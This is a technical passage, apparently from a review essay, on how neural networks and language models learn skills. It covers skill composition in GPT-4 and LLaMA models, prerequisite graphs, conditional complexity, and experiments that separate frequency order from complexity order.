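Much of GPT-4's decline comes from having to get everything right at once. Its average score for illustrating the requested skills fell only from 0.96 with two skills to 0.84 with six. If each of six skills independently had a 0.84 probability of success, all six would succeed about 35 per cent of the time, not far above the 29 per cent observed. Adding a skill therefore made the others only slightly harder for GPT-4.

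Yu and colleagues also compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Scores dropped off at two, three and three skills respectively. The direction of this result agrees with the theory, but it is only a weak test of the doubling rule. The three models had the same training data, so only one of the two quantities in the rule changed, and the drop-off point was measured in whole skills, which is coarse.

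#### Were the combinations new?

To estimate how many of GPT-4's successes were new combinations, the team used RedPajama, an open collection of training text. They removed the 17 skills that occur in at least 5 per cent of it and gave no credit for a skill if the answer mentioned it by name. The remaining skills had an average frequency of at most 0.0144 and the topics at most 0.0022. In a corpus of 50 billion sentences, the expected number of passages with five given skills and a given topic is then at most

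0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 0.07

At most about 7 per cent of the five-skill combinations occur in the corpus, but GPT-4 succeeded on 12 per cent, so more than a third of the combinations it succeeded on must have been absent from the corpus. With six skills, the figures are 0.1 per cent and 8 per cent, so nearly all of the successful combinations were new.

This is fairly strong evidence that GPT-4 did not learn combinations of skills one by one. But it depends on skills occurring independently, which the team checked only for pairs, and on RedPajama being similar to GPT-4's training data.

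Removing common skills also gives a rough test of whether models learn common skills first. GPT-4's score on combinations of five skills fell from 0.24 to 0.12 when common skills were removed, while its scores on two, three and four skills rose slightly. None of these scores give credit for skills the answer mentions by name. Only about 40 of the 100 five-skill combinations would have remained after the removal, so the fall could easily be noise.

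### Combining as a skill of its own

In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) used Skill-Mix to test whether a model that is good at separate skills is also good at combining them. They fine-tuned (further trained) LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on a small set of short texts by GPT-4, each illustrating one, two or three skills. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones, while the test combined skills from other categories, such as logic and reasoning about other people's beliefs.

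| Fine-tuning examples | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Single skills | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| One or two skills | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| One, two or three skills | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

Training on single skills nearly doubled the model's score on single skills but left its score on combinations of three almost unchanged. Training on combinations raised the score on combinations of three about ninefold, although none of the training texts combined the skills in the test. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to combine skills. They note that Arora and Goyal's theory doesn't cover this result, because it applies only to skills that appear in the training data.

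In the other theories' terms, combining skills is itself a skill, with its own use frequency, gain and complexity. Nearly all text needs several skills, so combining is used very often, and under both frequency order and efficiency order a network would learn at least simple forms of it early. The network could then handle many combinations with little extra learning. That would explain how a model could satisfy the skill-graph theorem without learning 10³² combinations separately.

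More recent work mostly supports this picture. In *Skill Neologisms* (2026), researchers gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model a special token for each of two logical skills it did poorly on. They trained the tokens separately, each on 300 examples that mixed its skill with up to two others but never with the other target skill. When they used both tokens together, the model illustrated both skills with high accuracy.

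*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the same model separately on single operations and on whole chains of operations. On new kinds of chain, the model scored 4.8 per cent before this training, 14.8 per cent after training on single operations, and 42.6 per cent after training on whole chains. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems in which the answer to one question feeds into another, then tested them on chains of three questions. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for one trained on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78 and 58 per cent.

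#### Differences between domains

Combining skills seems to be easier in some domains than in others. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on separate mathematical skills. The model often scored above 69 per cent on each skill, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined two of them. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found better transfer with programs that simulate bouncing objects. After training, its model solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems with unseen combinations, such as a rotating box that also moves, compared with almost none before.

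According to *RL Grokking Recipe*, the results differ because combining simulations mostly means merging pieces of code, whereas combining mathematical skills can require a new line of reasoning. This is plausible, but the two studies also differ in other ways.

The skill-graph theory does not account for such differences. Arora and Goyal allow a corpus to contain separate clusters of text, such as news and mathematics, but they can't predict how fast the loss falls in each. Their guarantee also applies only to text from the same source as the training data. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) shows why that restriction matters. Models trained on basic data-structure operations improved little on harder structures that needed unfamiliar operations, and only modestly when the same kind of task appeared in everyday language.

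### Combination size and complexity

Since larger composites come later, the skill-graph order resembles complexity order. But t counts skills and has no fixed relation to the local learning coefficient λ. If one general mechanism combines any skills, it adds to λ only once, and further composites add nothing. If every composite needs its own parameters, each one adds to λ. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) analyses the second case for a model that learns from examples in its prompt. If each step can be any of m basic skills, there are m^T possible T-step tasks. For a learner that treats each task as a single unit, the limit on its error grows in proportion to T.

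Size is also hard to separate from frequency, because larger composites are normally rarer. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) held both nearly constant. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. Each operation counts as one skill, so every puzzle with four numbers needs three skills. They also made the possible patterns of operations almost equally common in the training puzzles.

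The models still learned some patterns much sooner than others. Here is how often an answer was correct when its last operation was a division:

| Shape of the expression | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers on each side, as in (A + B)/(C + D) | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Three numbers on the left | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Three numbers on the right, as in A/(B − C/D) | 0.61 | 0.80 |

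Park and colleagues suggest that the last shape is hardest because the model writes from left to right, so it has to start the division before it has computed the divisor.

So neither the number of skills in a composite nor its frequency in the training puzzles fully explains how hard it is. However, the models had seen arithmetic before, and the patterns were probably not equally common in that earlier data. When the team trained on worked answers instead of rewards, the models learned the patterns in a different order. A fixed complexity for each pattern would not explain that change, so part of the difficulty seems to come from the training method, as it did with parity.

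### Learning as a chain reaction

In *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, Liao, Chang and Hong (2024) replace the scaling law with a simple learning rule on the same kind of graph. A learner acquires a skill when it meets a text in which that skill is the only new one. This may leave another text with only one new skill, and the process repeats until no such text remains.

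Suppose a text needs c skills on average, all skills are equally common, and there are R training texts per skill. Let q be the fraction of skills still unlearned at the end.

1. From the point of view of one skill, a text is useful if it contains no other unlearned skill, which has probability e^(−cq).
2. The average skill appears in cR texts, so it has cR × e^(−cq) useful ones on average.
3. A skill remains unlearned if it has no useful texts. Therefore

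q = exp(−cR e^(−cq))

When c = 3, a learner acquires about 24 per cent of the skills with 0.9 texts per skill and about 93 per cent with 1.1. The jump comes from a chain reaction in which each new skill makes more texts useful.

In this model, the order of learning depends on which skills appear together. A skill that appears with familiar skills is learned earlier than an equally common one that always appears with unfamiliar skills. Frequency still helps, because each additional text is another chance to learn the skill. At 1.1 texts per skill, the chance that a skill isn't learned is about 18 per cent if it appears in one text, but less than 1 per cent if it appears in three.

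In Liao and colleagues' model, more skills per text make learning harder. The jump comes at about 1 text per skill when c = 3 but at about 2.5 when c = 5. In Arora and Goyal's analysis, more skills per text strengthen the guarantee. The results are compatible because Arora and Goyal hold the error rate fixed, whereas Liao and colleagues ask how a learner reaches that rate. The threshold depends heavily on the learning rule. If a learner can pick up two new skills from one text, the jump at c = 5 comes at about 0.6 texts per skill.

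Liao and colleagues extend the model to several subjects, such as mathematics and physics, whose skills appear in some of the same texts. The chain reaction can then spread between subjects, so their thresholds coincide and there is no longer any order between them. A shared component similarly removed the order between two skills under the free energy formula.

#### Levels and plateaus

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) uses the same chain reaction for concepts, which play the role of quanta, and builds levels of skills on top of them. A model acquires an advanced skill once it has learned at least one related concept and the necessary skills from the level below. It can combine two skills directly if their concepts have appeared together often enough, or indirectly through a chain of such links.

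The ability to combine most skills then appears suddenly. In a random graph, a large connected group of skills forms only when the average number of links per skill exceeds 1. If d is that average, the share γ of skills in the group satisfies

γ = 1 − e^(−dγ)

A model can do a task that needs m skills if all of them are in the group, so its accuracy is at least about γ^m. For a task with four skills:

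| Average links per skill (d) | Share of skills in the group (γ) | Minimum accuracy (γ⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

Accuracy rises more smoothly if a task needs skills from many levels, but it rises in steps if the levels fall into separate clusters, so a plateau may come before another rapid improvement. In Arora and Goyal's theory, by contrast, the number of skills a model is guaranteed to be able to combine grows steadily as the loss falls.

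Nayak and Varshney assume the complexity order in their model instead of deriving it. Advanced skills come later because they require simpler ones, and because skills at higher levels must appear together more often to be linked, from about 1 time to about 1,100 in the worked example. The indirect links also rest on a strong assumption, that a network trained on many examples of skill A with B and of B with C can combine A with C. The results from *OMEGA* make that look optimistic for mathematics.

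*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) adds reasoning to this skill-graph model. It treats a language model's written reasoning as a random search over the skills the model has learned, with some chance of success at each step. A longer search can then solve tasks on which larger models had stopped improving. The order in which abilities appear would then depend partly on how much reasoning the tester allows, and a combination of skills may seem to emerge late only because the models had to answer without reasoning first.

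## Skills that need other skills first

Random skill graphs link texts to skills, but they don't specify whether a network could learn the skills in any order. A prerequisite graph links skills to other skills, so an arrow from counting to addition means that a network that can count learns addition more easily. Because of such arrows, a network can learn a common skill after a rare one, which wouldn't happen if it learned skills strictly in order of frequency.

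### What an arrow means

People can draw a prerequisite graph by hand. *CurLL*, a synthetic training set modelled on children's development from age 5 to 10, comes with a graph of 32 broad skills and 128 narrower ones. But a network may not need the same prerequisites as a child.

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, define the arrows by experiment. They draw an arrow from skill i to skill j if a model trained on equal parts of both reaches a given loss on j with no more total data than a model trained only on j. Half of the mixed data is about i, so an arrow means that learning i at least halves the number of examples of j the model needs.

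Many ways of dividing data into skills give no useful graph. When Chen and colleagues divided a set of instructions by type, 97 per cent of the possible arrows were present, so almost every type helped with the others. When they divided legal texts by source, only 4 per cent were present. For task categories in a large collection called Natural Instructions, the figure was 43 per cent.

An arrow in this sense doesn't always run from simple to complex. In three-digit addition, a model learned the ones digit in 32 per cent fewer steps when half its training was on the tens digit, although working out the ones digit doesn't require the tens digit. The definition therefore measures how much one skill helps with learning another, and two skills can help each other without either having to be learned first.

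### How prerequisites affect frequency order

A network can learn a common composite skill late because one of its components is rare. This is an exception to frequency order only if a component's uses inside composites don't count toward its frequency. Suppose a component appears alone in 1 example in 1,000, and also within twenty composites that each appear in 1 example in 500. Its frequency is 0.001 if only its appearances alone count, and about 0.04 if all its uses do. With all uses counted, frequency order puts the component ahead of every composite built on it, because a component can't be rarer than a composite that uses it.

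But a skill's use frequency, p, includes only examples on which the skill helps prediction, and a component skill may not help until the network has learned the others. In the task that combined two parities, learning one of them lowered the loss to half a bit, so the composite examples count towards each component's p. If the answer is the parity of several parts, a network that has learned all but one of them still does no better than guessing, so composite examples do little to help it learn the components, however common they are.

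### Compositional multitask sparse parity

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark tested this in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), using an extension of multitask sparse parity in which several control bits can be on at once instead of only one. Each control bit has its own set of task bits, the sets don't overlap, and the answer is the parity of all the task bits whose control bits are on. An example with one control bit on is atomic, and one with several on is composite.

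The main experiment used 64 task bits and four control bits, each of which was assigned its own 4 task bits. Each atomic subtask is therefore a parity of 4 bits, and the composite with all four control bits on is a parity of 16. Networks with two hidden layers, trained on the four atomic subtasks and the composite in equal shares, learned the atomic subtasks first. Of 40 such networks with different random starts, 27 learned the composite within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed no more than 200 million. None of another 40 networks trained on the composite alone learned it within 2 billion examples.

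The networks that failed had seen far more composite examples than the networks that succeeded. A successful network in the mixed runs typically saw about 40 million, because only a fifth of its data was composite. Raising the share of composite examples from 20 to 100 per cent stopped the networks from learning the composite, which is the opposite of what we would expect if networks learned the most common skills first.

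The likely reason is the size of the search. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose 4. A network that already computes the four atomic parities only has to combine four values. A network with two hidden layers can compute the parities in the first layer and combine them in the second, and such networks learned the composite much faster than networks with one hidden layer.

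This can't be the whole explanation, because networks with one hidden layer also benefited from the atomic examples, and 19 of 40 learned the composite. Perhaps the atomic subtasks also help by showing which 16 bits matter.

Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that developers can train self-driving cars without a broad collection of text. The experiment shows that a prerequisite can determine whether a network learns a skill, but not how often this happens in real data.

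### Holding frequency and difficulty fixed

In the mixed runs, the composite is harder than the atomic subtasks as well as dependent on them, so the order alone could be due to difficulty. Liu and colleagues, in *Physics of Skill Learning*, separated the two. A small network received 32 bits and had to compute three parities at once:

- the first two bits
- the third and fourth bits
- all four of these bits together.

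All three tasks came up on every example, so they had the same frequency. The network began to make progress on the third task just after mastering the first two.

Competition could also explain this result, since longer parities have smaller gradients at the start and the easier tasks might crowd them out. To control for this, Liu and colleagues replaced the third task with the parity of four other bits. The new task was equally common and, on its own, equally complex, but the first two tasks were no use for it, and the network learned it much later. The difference must therefore come from the overlap with the other tasks. The network may have reused the finished parities, or it may only have benefited from knowing which bits mattered.

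To simulate dependent skills, they added a factor B to their Resource model, in which skills compete for parameter changes. B multiplies a skill's learning speed, and it should stay near 0 until the prerequisites are in place and then rise to 1. (The formula they give is B = (s₁s₂)^γ with γ = 0.01, where s₁ and s₂ are the levels of the two components. That would put B above 0.9 when each component was only 1 per cent learned, so the exponent may be a misprint for a large number.)

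In one simulation of three skills, the second depended on the first and the third on the second. The first skill was the rarest and the third the most common. The model learned them from rarest to most common, the reverse of frequency order. Because the simulation built in these dependencies, the result illustrates the reversal but isn't evidence that it happens in real networks.

Some skills have alternative prerequisites. When a skill needed only one of two components, it could begin as soon as the faster one was ready. In a larger simulated graph with such alternatives, the skill at the end was not the last one learned.

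### Deep hierarchies with Zipf frequencies

Parity experiments have only two levels of skill. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) derive learning curves for data that has many levels and whose features follow a power-law distribution.

The data come from a random grammar. A label expands into a string of s symbols according to one of m rules, each of those symbols expands in the same way, and after L levels this produces a string of tokens. Each level has a vocabulary of v symbols. No two symbols can produce the same string, so a network can in principle work back from the tokens to the label. At one level, the k-th most common rule has a frequency f_k proportional to k^(−(1+a)). At every other level, all rules are equally common.

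Lower levels are prerequisites here because learning them makes the higher levels easier to learn. A hidden symbol can appear as m different strings. A network that recognises the symbol can treat all m strings as one case, so it needs fewer examples to learn the symbol's role at the next level up.

Cagnetta and colleagues assume that a network learns a rule once its effect on the correlations in the data is larger than the sampling noise. When the task is to name the label and the unequal rules are at the bottom level, the number of examples needed for the k-th rule is

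P_k = v × m^(L−1) / f_k

A rule that is half as common needs twice the data, and each extra level multiplies the data needed for every rule by m. With enough data, the error falls as the number of examples raised to the power −a/(1+a), the same exponent that Hutter found for a lookup table. Frequency therefore determines the slope of the learning curve, while depth determines how much data the network needs to reach that slope. Experiments with convolutional networks agreed closely with both predictions.

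When the task is to predict the last token from the others, depth sets the slope instead. From the second level up, each further level needs m² times as much data. One of their experiments had m = 8 rules, v = 32 symbols and strings of s = 2, which gives the exponent in three steps:

1. Each further level needs 8² = 64 times the data.
2. Each further level leaves m/v^(s−1) = 8/32, or a quarter, of the excess loss.
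3. Multiplying the data by 64 therefore divides the excess loss by 4, so the exponent is log 4 / log 64 = 1/3.

The frequencies of the rules affect the minimum loss and the details of the curve, but not its overall slope. Transformers followed the predicted slope whether the rules at the bottom level were all equally common or a single rule accounted for every case.

If language is built like this, a language model's loss exponent depends on how the levels of language fit together, and we can infer little from it about how often the model uses each skill. In the quantization model, by contrast, the exponent reflects those frequencies. Within a level, more common rules can still be learned first, because the data needed for a rule is still proportional to 1/f_k. In the example, a rule needs as much data as one that is 64 times rarer but one level lower.

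Natural language is less regular than this grammar. Its trees vary in shape, and what a phrase can contain often depends on context. Cagnetta and colleagues also used a power law at only one level of the grammar, but they expect their main conclusion to hold if every level has one.

### Components and composites in language models

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu and colleagues looked for this order in real language models. Their tasks included 38 composites of simpler ones. One composite, for example, turns "run" into "RUNNING" by adding "-ing" and capitalizing the result. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite passed the accuracy threshold no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it passed before one of them, and in 3 it passed before both.

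The 54 cases probably overstate the agreement. The saved copies of each model were about 20 billion tokens apart, and a composite counted as agreeing if it appeared in the same copy as its components. Composites that involved spelling a word backwards usually stayed at zero accuracy and tied for last place, so some of them agreed by default.

Some of the exceptions may not be real either. All three cases where the composite skill came before both of its components involved picking out a first letter. The separate test of that skill used whole sentences, while the composites used single words, so the component test may have been harder.

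The components also don't fully determine when a composite appears. Liu and colleagues predicted each composite's learning curve from the curves of tasks that the model represents in similar ways, with an average error of 7 to 20 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks, the error grew by 13.5 points on average. Composites thus seem to share something that their components lack, which fits the idea that combining skills is partly a skill of its own.

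None of this shows that the composites depended on their components. Composites tend to be both rarer and more complex than their components, so ordering skills by frequency or by complexity gives the same predicted sequence. Establishing dependence requires changing the training data.

In 2023, Chen and colleagues took models that had already trained on ordinary text and trained them on a skill together with the skills it depends on. One task was to follow a chain of statements about variables, such as "b is not y", where finding the third variable requires working out the first two. A model with 125 million parameters learned to find the third variable in 36 per cent fewer steps when it trained equally on all three than when it trained on the third alone. Only a third of the mixed data was about the third variable, so the model needed about a fifth as many examples of it.

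The effect was similar but smaller for writing questions in Spanish. Training on equal parts of question writing and question answering in both Spanish and English gave a 4 per cent lower loss than training on Spanish question writing alone, with a quarter as many examples of Spanish question writing. This is good evidence that related skills help, but the gain could come from knowledge the tasks share. It doesn't mean that a model has to learn any of them first.

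Their algorithm, Skill-It, uses the graph to choose training data. As training continues, the algorithm samples more data for skills the model hasn't learned yet and for skills that help it learn those. On the chains of statements, accuracy was about 36 points higher than with random sampling. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 1 billion tokens in proportions chosen by Skill-It scored higher on a standard set of tests than one trained on 3 billion tokens drawn evenly from all sources.

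### Conditional complexity

Prerequisites could be a third principle, alongside frequency and complexity, or they could be part of complexity order. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* brings them together by letting a skill's difficulty depend on what the network already knows. It calls this conditional complexity, κ, and defines it as d/s. Here d is how far the parameters have to move before the skill is reliable, and s is how much progress the gradient makes in that direction on an average example that needs the skill. Under plain gradient descent, learning time is then

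T ∝ κ/p

Computing x⁸, for example, is hard to learn directly but easy for a network that can already square a number, because squaring three times gives the answer.

If a network can't learn a skill without some component, κ is infinite until the network has that component. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) studies a similar case, in which a linear network has to infer a relation that never appears in its training data from others that do. The network can make this inference only after it has learned every relation the inference combines. If the training facts leave one of those relations undetermined, more training on the same facts should not help.

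#### A two-skill example

Here are two invented skills, a rare component and a common composite that builds on it:

| Skill | Use frequency (p) | κ without the component | κ with the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 0.01 | 1 | – |
| Composite | 0.05 | 20 | 1 |

The network learns the component after 1/0.01 = 100 units of time. Learning the composite directly would take 20/0.05 = 400 units, but once the network has learned the component, the composite takes only another 1/0.05 = 20. The network therefore learns the composite at 120 units, after the component, although the composite is five times as common. If the component never appeared by itself in the data, the network would learn the composite at 400 units, even if the composite were just as common as before.

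The order reverses if the composite skill is common enough. When the composite is more than 20 times as common as the component skill, the network learns the composite directly, before the component, in fewer than 100 units of time.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* reports a reversal of this kind in networks that learned parities and composites built on them:

| How many times more common the composite was | Composite learned first |
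|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 of 96 cases |
| 2 | 7 of 96 |
| 5 | 73 of 96 |

The components in that experiment helped but were not necessary. In a deeper version of the task, learning time was almost exactly proportional to 1/p, and each extra level increased it by only about 14 per cent. But in compositional multitask sparse parity, no network learned the composite without its components. How much a prerequisite matters seems to depend on how hard the composite is to learn directly.

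#### Conditional complexity and λ

One can also define a conditional local learning coefficient, which is the amount λ rises when a network that already has the component skill learns the composite one. If we order skills by the ratio pΔ/λ, using this conditional λ, a skill becomes more efficient once the network has its components.

But having the component reduces the composite's λ by at most the component's own λ. Any parameter setting that is nearly optimal for both skills is also nearly optimal for the composite alone, so the composite alone can't have a higher λ than the two together.

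Suppose the component has λ = 10, the composite adds 10, and each has a gain per use of 1. The component alone has a threshold of 10/0.01 = 1,000 and would need about 9,120 data points. Together, the two skills lower the loss by 0.06 and have λ = 20, which gives a threshold of 333, or about 2,620 data points. If the composite can't work without the component, a Bayesian learner acquires both at about 2,620 data points. The rare component doesn't delay the common composite, because the composite lowers the loss enough to make the component worth learning early.

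For the same reason, λ can't explain the failures in compositional multitask sparse parity. Removing the atomic subtasks leaves the network with less to learn, so the λ of the best solution can't rise. Yet the number of networks that learned the composite fell from 27 to 0. Training on the atomic subtasks had made the solution easier to find without making it simpler. In this experiment, κ acts like the search difficulty h that multiplies learning time under gradient descent, except that κ changes as the network learns.

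Prerequisites are therefore not really a third rival to complexity order and efficiency order. When skills share parameters, conditional λ can account for prerequisites within either one. Prerequisites can also guide the search, and those effects, which can be much larger, belong to the theory of training.

Conditional complexity is useful for prediction only if someone can measure it before the network learns the skill. Otherwise, almost any observed order would fit some choice of κ. In the number-naming experiment, the researchers estimated κ from how many groups of parameters changed as the network learned each candidate skill. The ratio p/κ was lower for skills the network learned later, as the theory predicts. But the researchers could calculate the ratio only after training, and they call their estimate of κ a simple proxy.

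## Tests that separate frequency from complexity

Most learning orders that researchers have observed fit both frequency order and complexity order, because common patterns in language tend to be simple. Telling the two apart requires data in which frequency and complexity vary independently, and few experiments have such data.

### Why common patterns tend to be simple

Simpler patterns in language tend to be more common, partly because a phrase can't occur more often than the words in it. For example, "of the" is at most as common as "of". Speakers strengthen the link by using short words for the things they mention most.

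N-grams show how little an observed order can settle. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it. A unigram model (n = 1) uses only how common each token is overall, and a bigram model uses the one preceding token. Language models pick up unigram statistics first and bigram statistics next. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens:

- The unigram table has 999 free probabilities, so its λ is about 500. It helps at every position.
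- The bigram table has 1,000 rows, one for each preceding token. Each row has a λ of up to about 500 and helps only after its own token.

If the whole bigram table is one skill, its λ is up to 500,000, and the unigram table comes first because it is simpler. If each row is a separate skill, the rows are about as complex as the unigram table, which then comes first because the network uses it at every position. Even the row for "the" helps at only about 7 per cent of positions. Efficiency order puts the unigram table first under both descriptions unless the gains are very unequal.

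### What a separating test needs

Suppose there are four skills with equal gains: one common and simple, one common and complex, one rare and simple, and one rare and complex. Frequency order and complexity order make opposite predictions for only one pair, the common complex skill and the rare simple one. For every other pair, either their predictions match or one of them predicts a tie.

Efficiency order predicts that this pair changes places at a particular point. Here is which of the two comes first if the common skill is ten times as common:

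| How many times more complex the common skill is | Frequency order | Complexity order | Efficiency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Common, complex | Rare, simple | Common, complex |
| 10 | Common, complex | Rare, simple | Tie |
| 20 | Common, complex | Rare, simple | Rare, simple |

So a good test would change one of the two ratios until the order flips, then check whether the flip happens where the ratios are equal.

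The experimenter also has to say whether the order is over network size, data or training steps, since the same skills can come in a different order for each. The experimenter has to know each skill's complexity in advance. Otherwise they may call whatever the network learned late "complex", and then no result could contradict the claim that networks learn simpler skills first.

### Parities at different frequencies

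The experiments with multitask sparse parity kept the difficulty of the subtasks equal and varied only their frequency. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* adds a control that changes which tasks are common. The researchers first trained a network on 64 parities of two bits each, with frequencies proportional to 1/rank. The rank correlation between a task's frequency and its learning time was −0.80, so the network tended to learn common tasks earlier. When they changed which parities were common, the correlations were −0.71 and −0.63. The order therefore followed the frequencies, and not because the common tasks happened to be easy, but the match was far from perfect even with tasks of the same form.

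In a separate hierarchy of 60 functions, both frequency and depth varied. A power law in frequency alone explained 91.4 per cent of the variation in learning time, and adding depth raised this to 93.2 per cent. In the fitted model, making a function ten times rarer delayed learning about as much as adding 17 levels of depth. But each level adds only a two-bit parity and one logical operation, so the experiment tested small differences in difficulty.

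The same work also includes the experiment that comes closest to a direct test of a common complex skill against a rare simple one. Composites were 1.1, 2 or 5 times as common as their components, and networks usually learned the composites first only when they were 5 times as common.

Ordering by frequency would put the composite first at all three ratios, and ordering by complexity would put the component first at all three, so neither rule fits these results. Ordering by usefulness, pΔ, does a little better. Learning a composite removes at most 0.81 bits of loss, because its answer is usually 1, compared with 1 bit for a component. The composite was therefore about 0.9, 1.6 and 4.1 times as useful as the component in the three conditions. This explains why the component was learned first at a frequency ratio of 1.1, but not why it was nearly always learned first at a ratio of 2.

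Efficiency order fits the result if the composite is between 1.6 and 4 times as complex as its component. This is plausible, since the composite depends on four bits and the component on two, but nobody measured λ. The component may also have helped the network learn the composite, in which case the two skills weren't independent. And the order was over training steps, where the difficulty of the search matters and λ may not. I think the result is good evidence that learning order depends on some ratio of frequency to difficulty, but almost no evidence about which measure of difficulty to use.

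The paper also derives scaling exponents for when rarer quanta need more parameters or more examples. These exponents have the same form as those that follow from efficiency order. The paper's experiments set both extra requirements to zero, so the obvious next step is to give the common parities more bits than the rare ones. Extra bits increase the difficulty of the search much faster than they increase λ, so this experiment could also show which of the two matters.

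### Easy and hard features

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, varied the difficulty and prevalence of features independently. Their networks took 32 binary inputs and output several features at once. An easy feature was the value of one input, and a hard one was whether the sum of four inputs was odd. The experiment that varied both difficulty and prevalence used two features of each kind, one present in 50 per cent of the examples and the other in 10 per cent.

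By the end of training, the networks computed all four features perfectly. But over 32 runs, the rarer feature of each kind accounted for less of the variation in the last hidden layer's activity than the more common one. Easy features also accounted for more of the variation than hard ones.

This test measures how strongly a network represents a feature, which is a poor guide to when the network learned it, so it falls short of the crossed test that the theories need. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the network still represented the easy feature more strongly. In image experiments, a ResNet (a type of neural network) represented shape most strongly even though it learned shape the slowest. *Representation biases* (2025), a later discussion of these results, likewise concludes that learning order explains only part of the difference.

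Prevalence here also differs from use frequency p, which is 1 for all four features because the network has to report each of them on every example. Prevalence instead changes the gain from learning a feature. If the network can't compute a feature, its loss on that feature is 1 bit when the feature is present half the time, but only 0.47 bits when it is present a tenth of the time, because "absent" is usually right. The experiment therefore crosses complexity with gain per use.

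A simpler experiment in the same work did record the order. The network was given one easy and one hard feature, each present half the time, and it learned the easy one almost at once and the hard one much later. Complexity order and efficiency order both predict this, while frequency order predicts a tie. The test was uneven, though, because a linear readout could recover the easy feature with at least 98 per cent accuracy before the network had been trained.

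### Facts above and below a critical frequency

Frequency is easier to control with facts, because a researcher can invent them and decide how often each one appears. Gu and colleagues trained models on mixtures of invented biographies and web text, and found a fairly sharp critical share of biographies above which accuracy began to rise. For models with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies, accuracy stayed near zero as the share rose from 10 to 25 per cent, and improved steadily only above 30 per cent. For models with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, accuracy was near zero at a 30 per cent share and about 80 per cent at a 40 per cent share.

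The number of training steps that a 70-million-parameter model needed grew in proportion to 1/share as the share fell from 80 to 40 per cent, as expected under plain gradient descent, but grew much faster below 40 per cent. At 25 per cent, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as a power law fitted to the higher shares predicted, and more than twice as many as an exponential curve predicted. The 1/p rule for learning time seems to hold while the model has spare capacity and to fail once a skill has to compete for it.

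Pan and colleagues found a similar cutoff with their own invented biographies. A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave wrong answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, however many passes it made over the data. Extra passes show the model each fact more times but don't change the fact's share of the data. So for a small model, a fact's share of the data matters more than the number of times the model sees it, which contradicts the quantization model's assumption of a fixed threshold of τ examples.

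Real facts behave similarly. Gu and colleagues tested models on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They used monthly views of the relevant Wikipedia pages as a stand-in for how often each fact appears in training text. For each model, they found the popularity above which it answered 60 per cent of questions correctly. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold generally fell as a power law in model size, with a different slope for each family. Pan and colleagues saw the same kind of cutoff in models they trained themselves on web text.

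None of these results separates frequency order from efficiency order, because the facts differ mainly in frequency. Complexity order doesn't explain why a network learns one birthplace before another.

A comparison by Gu and colleagues comes closer to separating frequency from complexity. They rewrote real Wikipedia biographies as short tuples of name, birth date and occupation, and added these to the original text. Tuples are simpler than prose, but they also make each fact more frequent because they take up so little space. When the tuples came to 10 per cent of the original biographies' length, each fact became about twice as common and the model learned four times as many facts. Discarding half of the biographies at random, as the team had done with the invented ones, doubled the frequency of the remaining facts without changing their form, and also quadrupled the number of facts learned.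 The simpler format therefore seems to have added little beyond the extra frequency, though this is a single comparison of rounded figures.

Gu and colleagues expect the threshold to differ between kinds of knowledge, because a scientific theory is harder to learn than a biography. Measuring the critical frequency for two kinds of knowledge whose complexity is known would directly test efficiency order.

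### Facts that are equally common

Pan and colleagues also report a result for the opposite case, in which frequency is fixed and the amount of information varies. Their data described 400,000 invented people, each with six attributes, including a birth date, a university and a major (main subject of study). In one version of the data, every person appeared equally often. Small models still learned attributes with fewer likely values, such as the major, before the others.

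Complexity order correctly predicts the result here, while frequency order predicts a tie. Efficiency order also predicts a tie if complexity is measured in bits, because every attribute then reduces loss by the same amount per unit of capacity.

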